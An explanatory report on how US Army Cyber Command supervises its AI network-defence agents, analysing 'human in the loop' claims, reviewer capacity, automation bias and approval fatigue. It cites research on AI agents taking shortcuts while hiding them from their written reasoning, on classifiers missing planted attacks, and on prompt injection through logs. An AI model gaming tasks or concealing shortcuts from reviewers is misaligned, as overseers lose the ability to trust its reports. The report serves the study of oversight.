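# Human oversight of AI agents at US Army Cyber Command

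## Army Cyber Command, its network and its AI agents

US Army Cyber Command (ARCYBER) is the headquarters that runs and protects the US Army's computer networks and attacks those of adversaries. In 2026 it began building AI agents, training them for jobs that its soldiers and civilians do, and letting them work on the Army's live networks. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that uses tools to pursue a task through many steps without a person dictating each one. The command's leader, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, told a conference in October 2026 that all of this work was "safeguarded human-in-the-loop", as Ceder (2026) reported in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*. The phrase usually means that a system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. Eubank also expects to give the agents more freedom as they learn.

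### The command and its network

ARCYBER has led the Army's cyber operations since 2010, both protecting the Army's own systems and secretly hacking military targets, according to Biddle (2026) in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*. It started with an authorised staff of 561 and had about 16,500 soldiers, civilian employees and contractors by its fourteenth anniversary, according to the U.S. Army. Eubank took command at its headquarters at Fort Gordon, Georgia, on 3 December 2025, according to Roman (2025) in *Chief of Staff of the Army promotes new commander as Barrett retires*. The U.S. Army also includes electromagnetic warfare and information operations in the command's mission, but Eubank has talked about AI agents almost entirely in connection with networks.

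The command also supplies forces to US Cyber Command, the joint headquarters that draws cyber units from all the services. On an older page about ARCYBER, US Cyber Command counted 42 teams among the forces it supplied, and listed the 780th Military Intelligence Brigade and the Army Cyber Protection Brigade among ARCYBER's units. The two commands have similar names, but one command's statements about AI do not necessarily apply to the other.

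The agents work on the Department of Defense Information Network (DODIN), the department's worldwide collection of networks, computers and services for storing and moving information. Officials now also call it the Department of War Information Network, following the administration's name for the department. ARCYBER is responsible for the Army's portion. Army Times' *What is the Army doing to secure and defend its cyber terrain* (2017) described that job as operating, maintaining and defending the network and managing all of its endpoints (the laptops, servers and other devices attached to it). Eubank said when he took command that his teams stop millions of potential intrusions a day.

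He usually describes the command's work with four verbs: operate, secure, defend and attack. His reported remarks don't define them, so the definitions here follow ordinary military usage. Operating a network means keeping it running, from the routers to the user accounts. Securing it means closing weaknesses before anyone exploits them, for instance by patching a known flaw. Defending it means finding and stopping a particular threat, such as an intruder who has already got in. Attacking a network means breaking into it or disrupting it, whether it is someone else's or, in a test, one's own.

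### Agents, work roles and teams

An agent has two main parts, a model and a harness. The model, often a large language model like those behind chatbots, produces text. The harness is ordinary software that turns some of that text into actions, such as searching network logs, then passes the results back to the model and repeats the cycle until the task ends. The harness matters for oversight because engineers can use it to limit which systems an agent can reach, whatever the model produces.

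ARCYBER also has AI tools that work more like assistants. *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026), a June article from the command, describes two of them: GuardianGPT, which lets soldiers question network data in plain English, and NimbusAI, which alerts analysts to likely threats. Both run on Gabriel Nimbus, the Army's main data platform for defensive cyber work. In Garrett's account, the soldier still assesses the threat and decides how to respond.

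The command organises its agents by work role, a defined job in the cyber force with its own training standard. Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*, reported that the department had 79 defined cybersecurity positions in November 2026, up from 76 a year earlier. Mark Gorak, an official in the office of the department's chief information officer, said the department was short 24,000 people in a cyber workforce of about 240,000. The shortage helps explain why a commander might want software that can fill a post, though the figures cover the whole department and nobody has published ARCYBER's share.

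A cyber protection team is a military unit that hunts for intruders on a network, searching for signs of them without waiting for an alarm, and helps to remove them. According to a Carnegie Mellon University profile of a military cyber officer, when the first such teams were forming, she helped to turn known habits of attackers into patterns that analysts could look for on live networks. The existing teams consist of people, though some have begun to use AI. *179th Cyber Protection Team Integrates Artificial Intelligence into Defensive Cyber Operations Training* (Hull, 2026) describes one whose soldiers practised defending systems the Army depends on to move and supply its forces.

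Before ARCYBER's agents work on the Army's network, they practise in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where software can run without affecting live systems.

### Task Force Lexington

The command was experimenting with agents before it had a unit for them. In August 2025, Eubank's predecessor, Lt. Gen. Maria Barrett, spoke of about a dozen AI projects, some agentic and at different stages of maturity, according to FedTech's *TechNet Augusta* (2025). The Army held an AI wargame with industry in April 2026, and ARCYBER set up Task Force Lexington that same month to build and train agents.

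Eubank made the task force public on 19 August 2026 at TechNet Augusta, a military technology conference in Georgia organised by AFCEA, a professional association for military communications. The two fullest accounts are DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* and AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*. Eubank told DefenseScoop that members of his command had travelled to the West Coast for advice and returned convinced that a small group should work only on AI. The command later sent the new team to the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley, to learn from industry engineers.

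The group is very small for a command of ARCYBER's size. Eubank told DefenseScoop that it had 8 to 10 civilians and service members, and he said "about 10" on the AFCEA panel. In August, a lieutenant colonel about to become a colonel led it. In October, Lawrence (2026) wrote in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* that the task force had started with nearly a dozen people under a colonel, a description similar enough that it could be the same group. No one has reported whether it has grown since.

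Those ten or so people develop the agents and the harnesses, train the agents, and take requests from anyone in the command who wants to use AI, even for help writing situation reports. According to DefenseScoop, they needed about 45 days to create and train agents that mimicked human workflows, and Eubank said they were "way ahead" of what he had expected.

The first work roles were developer, data engineer, host analyst and exploitation analyst. A host analyst examines individual computers for traces of an intrusion. An exploitation analyst, in normal military usage, works out how to get into a target's network, though Eubank did not say what the agent in that role does. At the annual conference of the Association of the United States Army (AUSA) in Washington on 12 October, he added analytic support and network analysts to the list and said the task force was sharing its tools with other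 military cyber organisations, including the Department of Defense Cyber Defense Command. The Southwest Ledger's *Army leaders discuss human-machine teams, artificial intelligence-enabled agents*, which quotes an Army press release on the August conference, says the agents are to "augment" cyber professionals.

### Which models the agents run on

Eubank said in August that the command had "purposely" avoided commercial frontier models, the most capable systems of the large AI companies. He wanted to show that the work could go ahead without those companies, though with some support from industry. Cost was also a factor, because AI companies usually charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes, and an agent that works through logs all day uses a great many. He also cited a lack of AI governance and said that without such governance "we're going to price ourselves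 out of business". His concern there seems to be more about spending than about control of the agents.

Neither DefenseScoop nor AFCEA reported which models the task force uses instead. Eubank's description would fit either downloadable models run on the Army's own computers or a smaller company's product. The choice of model would matter to anyone assessing the agents, since models vary a good deal in how reliably they follow instructions.

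It is unclear whether the choice still held at the end of 2026, because the latest statement on it dates from August. Lawrence's October article does not discuss it again, and in early December DefenseScoop's list of its stories on Eubank had nothing newer. Other parts of the military have chosen large companies or plan to. Mitchell (2026) reported in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* that the Army intends to add frontier models to Project Gatekeeper, its system for checking vendors' software. The Army has also picked Amazon Web Services and the technology firm World Wide Technology for Project Griffin, an effort to automate network defence that ARCYBER is to run through a different group, Task Force Secure. US Cyber Command's chief AI officer said in Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) that the command wants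 the strongest models it can get, regardless of vendor or even country of origin. None of these is a decision about Task Force Lexington's agents.

### The agents the command has described

In August, Eubank listed a red team made up of agents. A red team attacks its own side's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before an enemy does.

Eubank also gave the number 17, but two news reports differ on what it counts. DefenseScoop reported that the command employed "17 agentic mission elements and cyber protection mission elements" that searched the DODIN every day, which suggests that the 17 include both kinds. AFCEA reported 17 agentic mission elements "along with" cyber protection team mission elements, which suggests that all 17 are agentic and that the cyber protection elements are additional and might be human. Both reports paraphrase Eubank, so there is no direct quotation to show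 which is right. The number of agents may not be 17 either, because a mission element in the human force is a detachment of a larger team, and Eubank did not say how many agents make up one of his.

In October, Lawrence reported that the task force had "mapped out" a cyber protection team made up entirely of agents. Eubank said that the task force had built and trained the agents for the various roles and run them in a sandbox, and that people had let agents work inside the Army's network "over time". So some agents do work on the live network, and the command has a plan for a whole team of them. But in the remarks Lawrence reported, Eubank did not claim that the team operates as a unit, with agents handing work to one another on a real hunt as the members of a human team would.

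### Defending, testing and attacking

"Agents that attack networks" can describe very different activities, and press coverage tends to conflate them. Eubank also blurred the distinction in August, when he spoke of a turning point "as we operate, secure, defend, and attack the network", as though all of these involved a single network.

Most of the work he has described is defensive. Agents look for intruders on the Army's own network, where the command controls the machines and can, at least in principle, undo a mistake. If an agent gets something wrong there, Army users will probably lose a service or an intruder will go unnoticed.

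The agentic red team uses an attacker's methods on its own side's systems. It can do damage if it goes beyond the agreed targets, but the systems' owner has consented to the test and knows whom to call.

The target of a cyberattack does not consent to it, and a mistake may hit a third party's systems or provoke a response from another state. The Army has human units for this work, such as the 780th Military Intelligence Brigade and the 11th Cyber Battalion, which sends small cyber and electronic warfare teams into the field. It will soon add a second battalion of this kind, as Ceder (2026) reported in *US Army to stand up second expeditionary cyber battalion in coming months*. It is much harder to establish how much the Army uses AI agents in attacks. Ceder's report on human oversight cites Eubank as saying that the command uses AI to attack networks, but gives no example. An editorial in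 The BYTE, the 780th's magazine, mentions AI in "even offensive cyber", but refers to government and defence in general. The most specific evidence concerns ECHOTRIBBLE, a programme still in development that would use agents against adversaries' systems, which Biddle revealed from leaked ARCYBER documents. Readers can therefore infer little about agents used against other networks from an assurance about agents on the Army's own.

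### The public record

Since September 2026, official texts have often called artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI. When Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber advisor, promised "agentic SI" for network defence in October, he meant ordinary AI agents. Harper (2026) explains in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* that SI is the administration's preferred name for AI. Not everyone has adopted the term, and Gorak was still saying "AI" in November.

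The public record on ARCYBER's agents consists mainly of conference speeches and press interviews, along with Army press releases, unit publications, solicitations to industry and one set of leaked documents. Much of it comes from a single officer speaking on two days, 19 August and 12 October 2026. Some of his remarks are quoted directly, but others, including those on the 17 elements, are available only in a reporter's paraphrase. The command has not released the rules its agents work under or any test results.

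## What "human in the loop" means in the command's account

In "human in the loop," the loop is the cycle in which a machine takes in information, picks an action and carries it out. An AI agent repeats this cycle many times in a single task. A person in the loop must agree before the machine continues, while a person on the loop watches it run and can step in. Eubank has used both terms for ARCYBER's agents. Reporters have also described daily check-ins and checks between tasks, which give people less control than approving each action would.

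The Pentagon's best-known definitions of the term come from Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a weapon with a human in the loop engages only targets that an operator has selected. With a human on the loop, the weapon engages targets itself, but an operator monitors it and can halt it. With the human out of the loop, it selects and engages targets without further help. The directive requires weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not mean a human in the loop. It excludes cyberspace capabilities, so it does not bind ARCYBER to any particular meaning of the term.

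The directive may change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the procedures under it, and Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary with concerns about any revision that would curtail human judgement over the use of force.

### Four arrangements

"Human in the loop" usually means that the agent proposes each action and waits for a person to approve it. The person can block any proposed action, and if they are busy or asleep, the agent cannot act.

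Live watching, or "human on the loop", reverses the default, so an action goes ahead unless the watcher notices it in time and stops it. An agent may delete a file faster than the watcher can reach the stop button, though the watcher can still prevent whatever the agent would have done next.

In review after the task, a person checks the agent's finished work. The reviewer cannot prevent what the agent has already done, but can sometimes undo it, can keep others from relying on a wrong result, and can correct the agent before it gets more work.

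With no supervision, nobody routinely checks the agent during the task or afterwards, so people learn of a mistake when its effects reach them. The protection left is whatever engineers built in beforehand, such as a harness that gives the agent no access to certain systems.

In the strict sense, "human in the loop" requires a person to approve each action, but the term is also used more broadly. The Congressional Research Service counts some "fire and forget" missiles as human-in-the-loop weapons because a person chooses the target, even though the missile then guides itself. Someone could likewise approve an AI agent's whole plan instead of a single command, and an agent with permission to "find and remove the intruder" would have a lot of discretion.

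### A host search under each arrangement

In an invented case, a host analyst agent searches a server at an Army depot for signs of an intruder. It reads the server's logs, which record the programs that ran and the accounts that signed in. It finds a program that nobody seems to have installed and copies it to another machine for analysis. The agent then concludes that an intruder controls the server. Its next step would be to cut the server off from the network, which would keep the intruder from reaching other machines but also keep the depot's staff from using the server.

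| Arrangement | Reading the logs | Copying the file | Cutting off the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | A person agrees to every search | A person can refuse the copy | A person can refuse, or warn the depot first |
| Live watching | A person can end the search | A person can interrupt a slow copy, but probably not a quick one | A person can prevent it only if the agent announces the step and pauses |
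| Review after the task | A reviewer can notice logs that the agent skipped | A reviewer can delete the copy | A reviewer can reconnect the server, but the depot has lost the time in between |
| No supervision | Nobody checks the search | The copy stays where the agent put it | Depot staff find out when the server stops responding |

The choice of arrangement matters most at the last step. Someone asked to approve it could call the depot, learn that staff were loading an urgent shipment, and find another way to contain the intruder, while a reviewer would learn about the shipment afterwards. Copying can also cause trouble that nobody can fully reverse, for instance if the agent puts a classified file on a machine that should not hold classified material.

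Requiring approval for an agent's actions does little to catch an intruder the agent misses. If the agent reads the logs and wrongly reports that the server is clean, it proposes no action for anyone to refuse. A reviewer who rereads the logs might catch the error, so a careful command would want some review after the task even if it also required approvals.

Approving every log search would be tedious, since one hunt could involve hundreds. A more practical design would let the agent search the logs freely while someone watched, but require it to get permission before cutting off the server. A single task can therefore combine several kinds of oversight, so a label for the whole task can be wrong about some of its steps.

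### What Eubank and other officials have said

In the spring, officials were mostly discussing how much autonomy to allow. In late April, an official at US Cyber Command, the joint headquarters, told Axios that the command would "never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool", although it was testing different levels of oversight. The official was talking about the joint command's tools, so the statement does not establish how ARCYBER supervises its own.

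Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* (2026) reports that, after the Army's wargame that month, Eubank was still asking which parts of network defence AI should handle autonomously. Pugh, the Army's cyber adviser, wondered whether the amount of human involvement should depend on the situation, with the Army accepting more risk in a conflict than in peacetime. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) reports that the participants also discussed which processes the Army could eventually automate fully, and quotes Eubank as saying that the effort was "not just about augmenting the human". None of these remarks describes how people were supervising agents already in use.

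At TechNet Augusta on 19 August, Eubank described agents that were already working. "They get set on a mission with a human watching," he said, according to AFCEA. That fits live watching if the person can also stop the agent, which he did not mention. He added that agents deliver results and that people teach them the right way when they make a mistake, which sounds more like review after the task. He also said that "humans are in and on the loop as we operate, defend and attack". Taken literally, this covers both approval and live watching, but he did not say which kind of oversight applied to which tasks.

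Two other remarks from that panel concern guardrails and accountability rather than supervision. Eubank said that he and his colleagues met every day to decide on guardrails for the agents. Such meetings set limits in advance but do not give anyone a way to stop a particular action. He also said that humans were "all responsible for risk", but a commander can be responsible for an action that nobody had a chance to prevent.

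Other accounts of the August conference are less specific or second-hand. The Army's press release, as quoted by the Southwest Ledger, said that agents "operate under human supervision", which could describe any of the arrangements except the last. TechRadar's *US Army's AI agents are learning real cyber jobs*, which credits Breaking Defense, reported that personnel review an agent's output before directing it to its next assignment, so the review comes after the task but before the agent starts another.

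Eubank made his broadest claim at the AUSA conference on 12 October, where he said, according to Ceder, "All work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop." In the strict sense, that would mean a person approved every action by every agent, but the practices described in the same article are looser. Ceder wrote that personnel watch agents as they perform routine tasks, while a governance board decides which agents may work unsupervised. He added that every team of agents checked in with the human team daily and was not operating alone. Lawrence, reporting on the same talk, described operators who check an agent's work on the network and retrain it before the pair moves on to the next task. These descriptions of the practices are all paraphrases, and Eubank's own words may have been more exact.

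At a daily check-in, people learn what the agents have done since the last one, rather than approving each action beforehand. If an agent cut off the depot's server just after the morning check-in, the server could stay offline until the next morning unless someone was also watching. People may also have a lot to review, since Eubank said that an agent could do in two days what had taken an officer six months. The check-ins may be in addition to closer supervision, and "not operating alone" would fit a team with a person present all day. But none of these accounts describes an agent stopping partway through a task to wait for permission.

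The check between tasks is harder to classify because it depends on how big a task is. Checking the result of one log search before the next begins comes close to approving each action. But if a task is a week's hunt through a thousand computers, the check is review after the fact, and the agent could have done a good deal of damage by then. Neither Lawrence nor TechRadar reported how long a task lasts.

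Eubank probably uses "human in the loop" more broadly than its usual meaning. In the October talk he said that the command was deciding what agents should "do on their own versus have a human in the loop". With only those two categories, any oversight counts as having a human in the loop, including live watching and a daily check-in. It seems unlikely that the command instead tightened its control after August and replaced watching with approval for all work, because Eubank also said on 12 October that the command opens up the agents' framework as they learn.

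### Reading a network and changing it

Most of what Eubank has said could fit a sensible policy. ARCYBER may let its agents read logs and write reports while someone watches or checks the results later, but require approval before they change anything on the network. The depot agent could then search the server on its own but would need permission to disconnect it. "In and on the loop" would fairly describe that policy. The October statement would still be imprecise, but it would be right about the actions most likely to cause harm.

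The policy makes sense because a report has no effect until somebody acts on it, so reviewing it before use can prevent nearly as much harm as approving each step that went into it. The 179th Cyber Protection Team worked this way when it tried out AI tools, including Google's Gemini, in training. Hull reported that the tools helped to organise technical data and speed up the drafting of risk management and mission defence plans, and that soldiers reviewed and validated all the outputs.

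A change to a network takes effect at once and can spread. In November, Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton, who leads the department's Cyber Defense Command, asked an audience to imagine automating a configuration change in their own systems and said the "second- and third-order effects" would be serious (Harper, 2026, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era*). He thinks the department has to automate such changes to keep pace with adversaries, but that it needs simpler, more standard networks first, and enough visibility to control what the software does.

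Pugh made a similar distinction after the April wargame, telling Breaking Defense that the Army was already "fantastic at leveraging AI for detection" and now wanted agents that could also take "a response action". In August he said that Project Griffin would let agents respond "in conjunction with a human operator, or perhaps in the future even autonomously", according to AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*. This suggests the Army still saw response without a human operator as something for later, at least in that project. Griffin is separate from Task Force Lexington, though, and its rules may differ.

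The charitable interpretation has two problems. Eubank has not drawn this line in any reported remark. He spoke of "all work" in October, and in August he applied "in and on the loop" to operating, defending and attacking, although operating a network often means changing it. Agents that only read are also at risk, because an intruder can plant text in a log or file in the hope that the agent's model will treat it as an instruction. DefenseScoop reported that Sok, an Army official who discussed Griffin with industry in August, warned that vulnerable agents "roaming around" would give adversaries something new to attack.

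ARCYBER could confirm much of this reading by publishing a list of actions that its agents cannot take without permission. If the reading is right, the list would include cutting off a computer, disabling an account and changing a firewall rule. It would also help to know what happens when nobody answers a request. Whatever term the command uses, a person is in the loop if the request lapses, but only on the loop if the agent goes ahead after a minute without an answer.

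How the command enforces the list matters too. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". The same could be true of a software agent. If the harness blocks the agent from cutting off a server until a person approves, the control holds even when the model makes a mistake, whereas an instruction to ask first works only if the model follows it.

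Records from actual missions would be the best evidence. The Army has asked for a "complete and automated audit trail" of every action by IRON, the automated response system it wants under Project Griffin, according to DefenseScoop. ARCYBER has not said whether Task Force Lexington's agents keep such a trail. If it recorded who approved each change and when, it would show whether approval came before the change or at the next day's check-in.

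## Whether people can check work done at the agents' speed

If an agent works much faster than people do, it can produce more than they have time to check. Ceder paraphrased Eubank as saying at the AUSA conference in October that an ARCYBER agent could finish work in two days that had taken an analytics support officer six months. People in that role usually build the searches and statistical methods that other analysts run over network data. Ceder did not report what the work was, whether the officer had other duties during the six months, or whether the two days included any checking.

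Six months is about 126 working days, so the agent, which took two days, worked about 63 times as fast as the officer. As an illustration, if someone checked the result at the officer's original pace, checking 5% of it would take 6.3 days, about three times as long as the agent took to produce all of it. Ten people, roughly all of Task Force Lexington, checking full-time at that pace for two days would get through about 16%.

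Checking is usually quicker than doing the work, though, and the table shows how much that could help if a single reviewer starts when the agent finishes.

| Review | Days of checking | Days in total | Compared with the officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 63 times as fast |
| 5% of the work, at the officer's pace | 6.3 | 8.3 | 15 times as fast |
| All of the work, at ten times the officer's pace | 12.6 | 14.6 | 9 times as fast |
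| All of the work, at the officer's pace | 126 | 128 | Slightly slower |

Even with a full check at ten times the officer's pace, the job would take about three working weeks instead of six months. But if the agent kept working, it could finish six more jobs of the same size during the 12.6 days the reviewer spent on the first, so the command would need six or seven full-time reviewers per agent to keep up.

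### Making review cheaper

Some results are much easier to check than to produce. If an agent reports that an intruder's program is running on a server, it can point to the file and the log entry, and an analyst can confirm both in minutes. If it reports that the server is clean, it has no such evidence to point to, so a quick check is least likely to catch an intruder the agent missed, and the analyst may have to repeat most of the search.

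The same problem arises when soldiers use AI to reverse-engineer compiled programs. In The BYTE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Maj. Austyn Krutsinger writes that a language model can read in seconds code that would take a person days, but that a person still needs time to review the analysis. A reviewer can test a flaw the model reports, but confirming that a program has no flaws is far harder because a flaw may be a single instruction among hundreds of thousands.

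Sampling works well when mistakes are common or each one does little harm. Capt. Laura Wissmann writes in the same issue that the Army used AI to update 300,000 personnel descriptions in a week, a job that would have taken one person more than five years. At that person's pace, each description would take a little over two minutes, so checking every one might take nearly as long as writing them. A reviewer who checked 300 at random and found no errors could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% were wrong. Almost 3,000 could still be wrong, which may be tolerable in personnel records. Sampling is much less reassuring in a hunt. If an agent searches 1,000 computers and misses an intruder on one, a reviewer who rechecks 50 at random has only a 5% chance of picking that computer.

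Reviewers can also start with the work in which a mistake would do the most harm, for example by checking a proposal to disconnect a server before they check a routine report. Somebody, or some software, must first identify the serious items. First-line analysts on security teams already sort alerts this way, either closing each one or passing it on. If an agent takes over this job, it decides which alerts people see, and they may never see one that it wrongly closes. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), which tests agents on investigating alerts by searching a live store of security logs, describes their use for reliable first-line sorting as "largely underexplored".

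Software can also do the checking. In Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's agent for writing software, a classifier examines each action the agent proposes and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. It missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so the classifier may miss a smaller share in ordinary use.

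An automated check can miss the same things the agent misses, particularly if both run on similar models. It may also rely too heavily on other software. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) investigates whether this happens when AI models audit code with the help of a conventional scanner. A classifier that looks only at proposed actions is no better than human approval at catching an intruder the agent has overlooked.

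### How well people supervise automated work

Researchers studied automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it, in aviation and other monitoring jobs well before AI agents existed. It leads people to make errors of commission, in which they follow bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. At ARCYBER, approving the disconnection of a healthy server would be an error of commission, and accepting a false report that a server was clean would be an error of omission.

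The bias persists with newer AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion marked as coming from AI when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Redoing part of a network hunt takes far more effort than changing a label. But according to the report, the strength of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable for the result, so soldiers might do better than these participants.

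The evidence on security analysts is thinner. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with 25 people who work in security operations centres, which monitor organisations' networks. Over-reliance on AI was a central concern. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), about an AI assistant in a working centre, cites an experiment with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries written by AI alone often left out critical details or got facts wrong, while analysts who wrote with AI's help could save effort and produce more readable summaries. An ARCYBER team that relied on an agent's summary at the daily check-in could miss the same kind of detail.

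Most analysts in these studies were using an assistant, which leaves more of the work with them than an agent does. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) surveys the research and includes a field study of 45 analysts who sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months. They used it most often to understand commands (31%) and generally did not hand over high-stakes decisions. The survey also covers a 2023 Microsoft trial in which 149 novices worked about 26% faster and were 7% more accurate with the company's security assistant. These gains are small next to Eubank's factor of 63, but the novices were still doing the task themselves and could notice mistakes along the way.

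Analysts still need to use judgement when an AI's suggestions are good. *ContextBuddy* (2025) used statistical models to simulate analysts trying to detect intrusions. When the simulated analysts adopted the AI's suggestions only because this made them more confident, their results could get worse, even in highly accurate setups. Real analysts may behave differently, but *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) notes that people also accept suggestions more readily from a model that sounds confident, whether or not it is right.

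### Approving actions and watching for mistakes

There are much better numbers on people who approve coding agents' actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. The company reported in August that users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone does not show that users were careless.

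To test whether people would notice a bad request, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands.

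The results also raise doubts about relying on people to catch what automated checks miss. The classifier let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only 6 of those, about 5%. Most of the dangerous commands the testers refused were ones the classifier had already caught.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison, and the testers were not protecting their own systems. A soldier responsible for a live network might read requests more closely. But the planted commands were unusually easy to judge. A command to disconnect a server looks the same whether or not the agent is right about the intruder, so the person approving it has to examine the evidence as well as the command.

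People may pay more attention when they have fewer and larger decisions to make. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of its requests for permission. They may have rejected many of the plans because they preferred a different approach, not because they had safety concerns, but the gap is still a further reason for ARCYBER to reserve approvals for a few serious actions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems an organisation depends on from day to day), which would include much of the Army's network.

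Anthropic's earlier research is more encouraging about people who watch an agent instead of approving each step. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that experienced users had moved from approving actions to monitoring them.

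That seems plausible, but it does not show that they were catching dangerous actions. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The median turn also lasted only about 45 seconds, and staying alert for that long is much easier than watching an agent for two days.

*Trusting the Tool* notes in its review of earlier research that having people reach their own answer before they see the machine's reduces over-reliance. An analyst could examine a server's logs and record a verdict before opening the agent's report. This takes nearly as much time as doing the work without an agent, so it would suit checking a small sample of reports better than routine review.

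### When the agent's own account is incomplete

A reviewer short of time may read the agent's account of its work instead of the underlying evidence. Many models write out their reasoning while they work, and this text can reveal a shortcut, such as marking a computer as clean after reading only part of its logs. But the text can become less revealing if training rewards or penalises what the model writes in its reasoning, for instance by penalising it for writing about shortcuts.

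In October, Google reported on a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on a model's reasoning (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026; figures quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, even though signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. In a comparable run without this pressure, the frequency of such words stayed about the same, which suggests that the pressure caused the change.

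This could mislead a reviewer, as a rough calculation shows. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and the number then rose in line with the signs in its solutions, it would take 126 by the end. It would mention about 89 of them in its reasoning at the start and 80 at the end. Someone who read only the reasoning would think the model had improved slightly, when it was taking about a quarter more shortcuts.

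Whether ARCYBER runs this risk depends on how it corrects its agents. If "retraining" means rewriting an agent's instructions, the underlying model stays the same. If the task force trains the model itself and penalises it for writing about shortcuts, the model could mention them less often while still taking them. The command could also acquire a model that already has this problem from another developer. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research has found that Anthropic repeatedly put pressure on its models' written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), by accident during training (*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*). It warns that later models could partly inherit the habit if developers use the affected models to start off their training.

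Newer models may take fewer shortcuts. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat during complex tasks. Task Force Lexington may not benefit, because in August it was avoiding commercial frontier models.

Reviewers can check an agent's account against records that the agent does not write. The harness can log every search and command automatically. If an agent reports that it examined 1,000 computers but the log shows searches on only 940, the reviewer knows that something is wrong. The log will not show whether the agent understood what it read, so it is better for finding skipped work than bad judgement.

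### The argument from speed

The command argues that these difficulties are worth accepting because people working alone are too slow. Ceder paraphrases Eubank as telling the October audience that AI let the command sift through huge amounts of data at machine speed and freed people to work on critical problems. According to Lawrence, Army officials have said that adversaries are already using AI against the United States and that it is too powerful not to use against those threats.

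Four researchers at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point make this argument more fully in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026). They cite an attack that Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which an agent running on the company's Claude model broke into several networks with little human direction. Defenders, they write, must now react to attacks that move "at the speed of LLM token generation". Maj. Gabrielle Nesburg, an Air Force cyber officer, similarly contrasts the time people need to plan a defence with the automation available to adversaries in *Agentic AI Analysis from a CMIST National Security Fellow* (Weingartner, 2026).

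*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* explains that human analysts in security operations centres also risk overlooking real threats, because they face so many alerts, many of them false. An agent that reads every log and sometimes makes mistakes could find more intruders than a team that has time for only a tenth of the logs, even if people check little of the agent's work.

But any speed the command gains by reviewing less comes from giving up supervision. It can fairly credit the full 63-fold gain to supervised agents only if the two days included the supervision. Dotterrer and colleagues argue that even when a response is urgent, operators need to understand why a defensive agent acted and judge whether to step in, because a wrong action can disrupt friendly systems or open gaps for an adversary.

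The harm a delay does also depends on the job. Work that could take an officer six months was probably not a response to an attack in progress, and the command would still have finished it far sooner even with a week or two of checking. When an intruder is moving from one machine to the next, even a few minutes can matter. The need for speed is therefore a much better reason to act quickly in an emergency than to review analysis lightly, and Eubank's example seems to be analysis.

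### What ARCYBER could measure

A test with planted errors, like Anthropic's, would show whether the command's reviewers catch mistakes. Testers could occasionally replace an agent's proposed action with a harmful one that was blocked from taking effect. They could also remove a genuine finding from an agent's report and see whether the reviewer noticed. This would test whether reviewers catch missed intruders, which they cannot do by approving actions. ARCYBER would need to publish the share of errors caught and the number of trials, and say whether reviewers got worse over a long shift.

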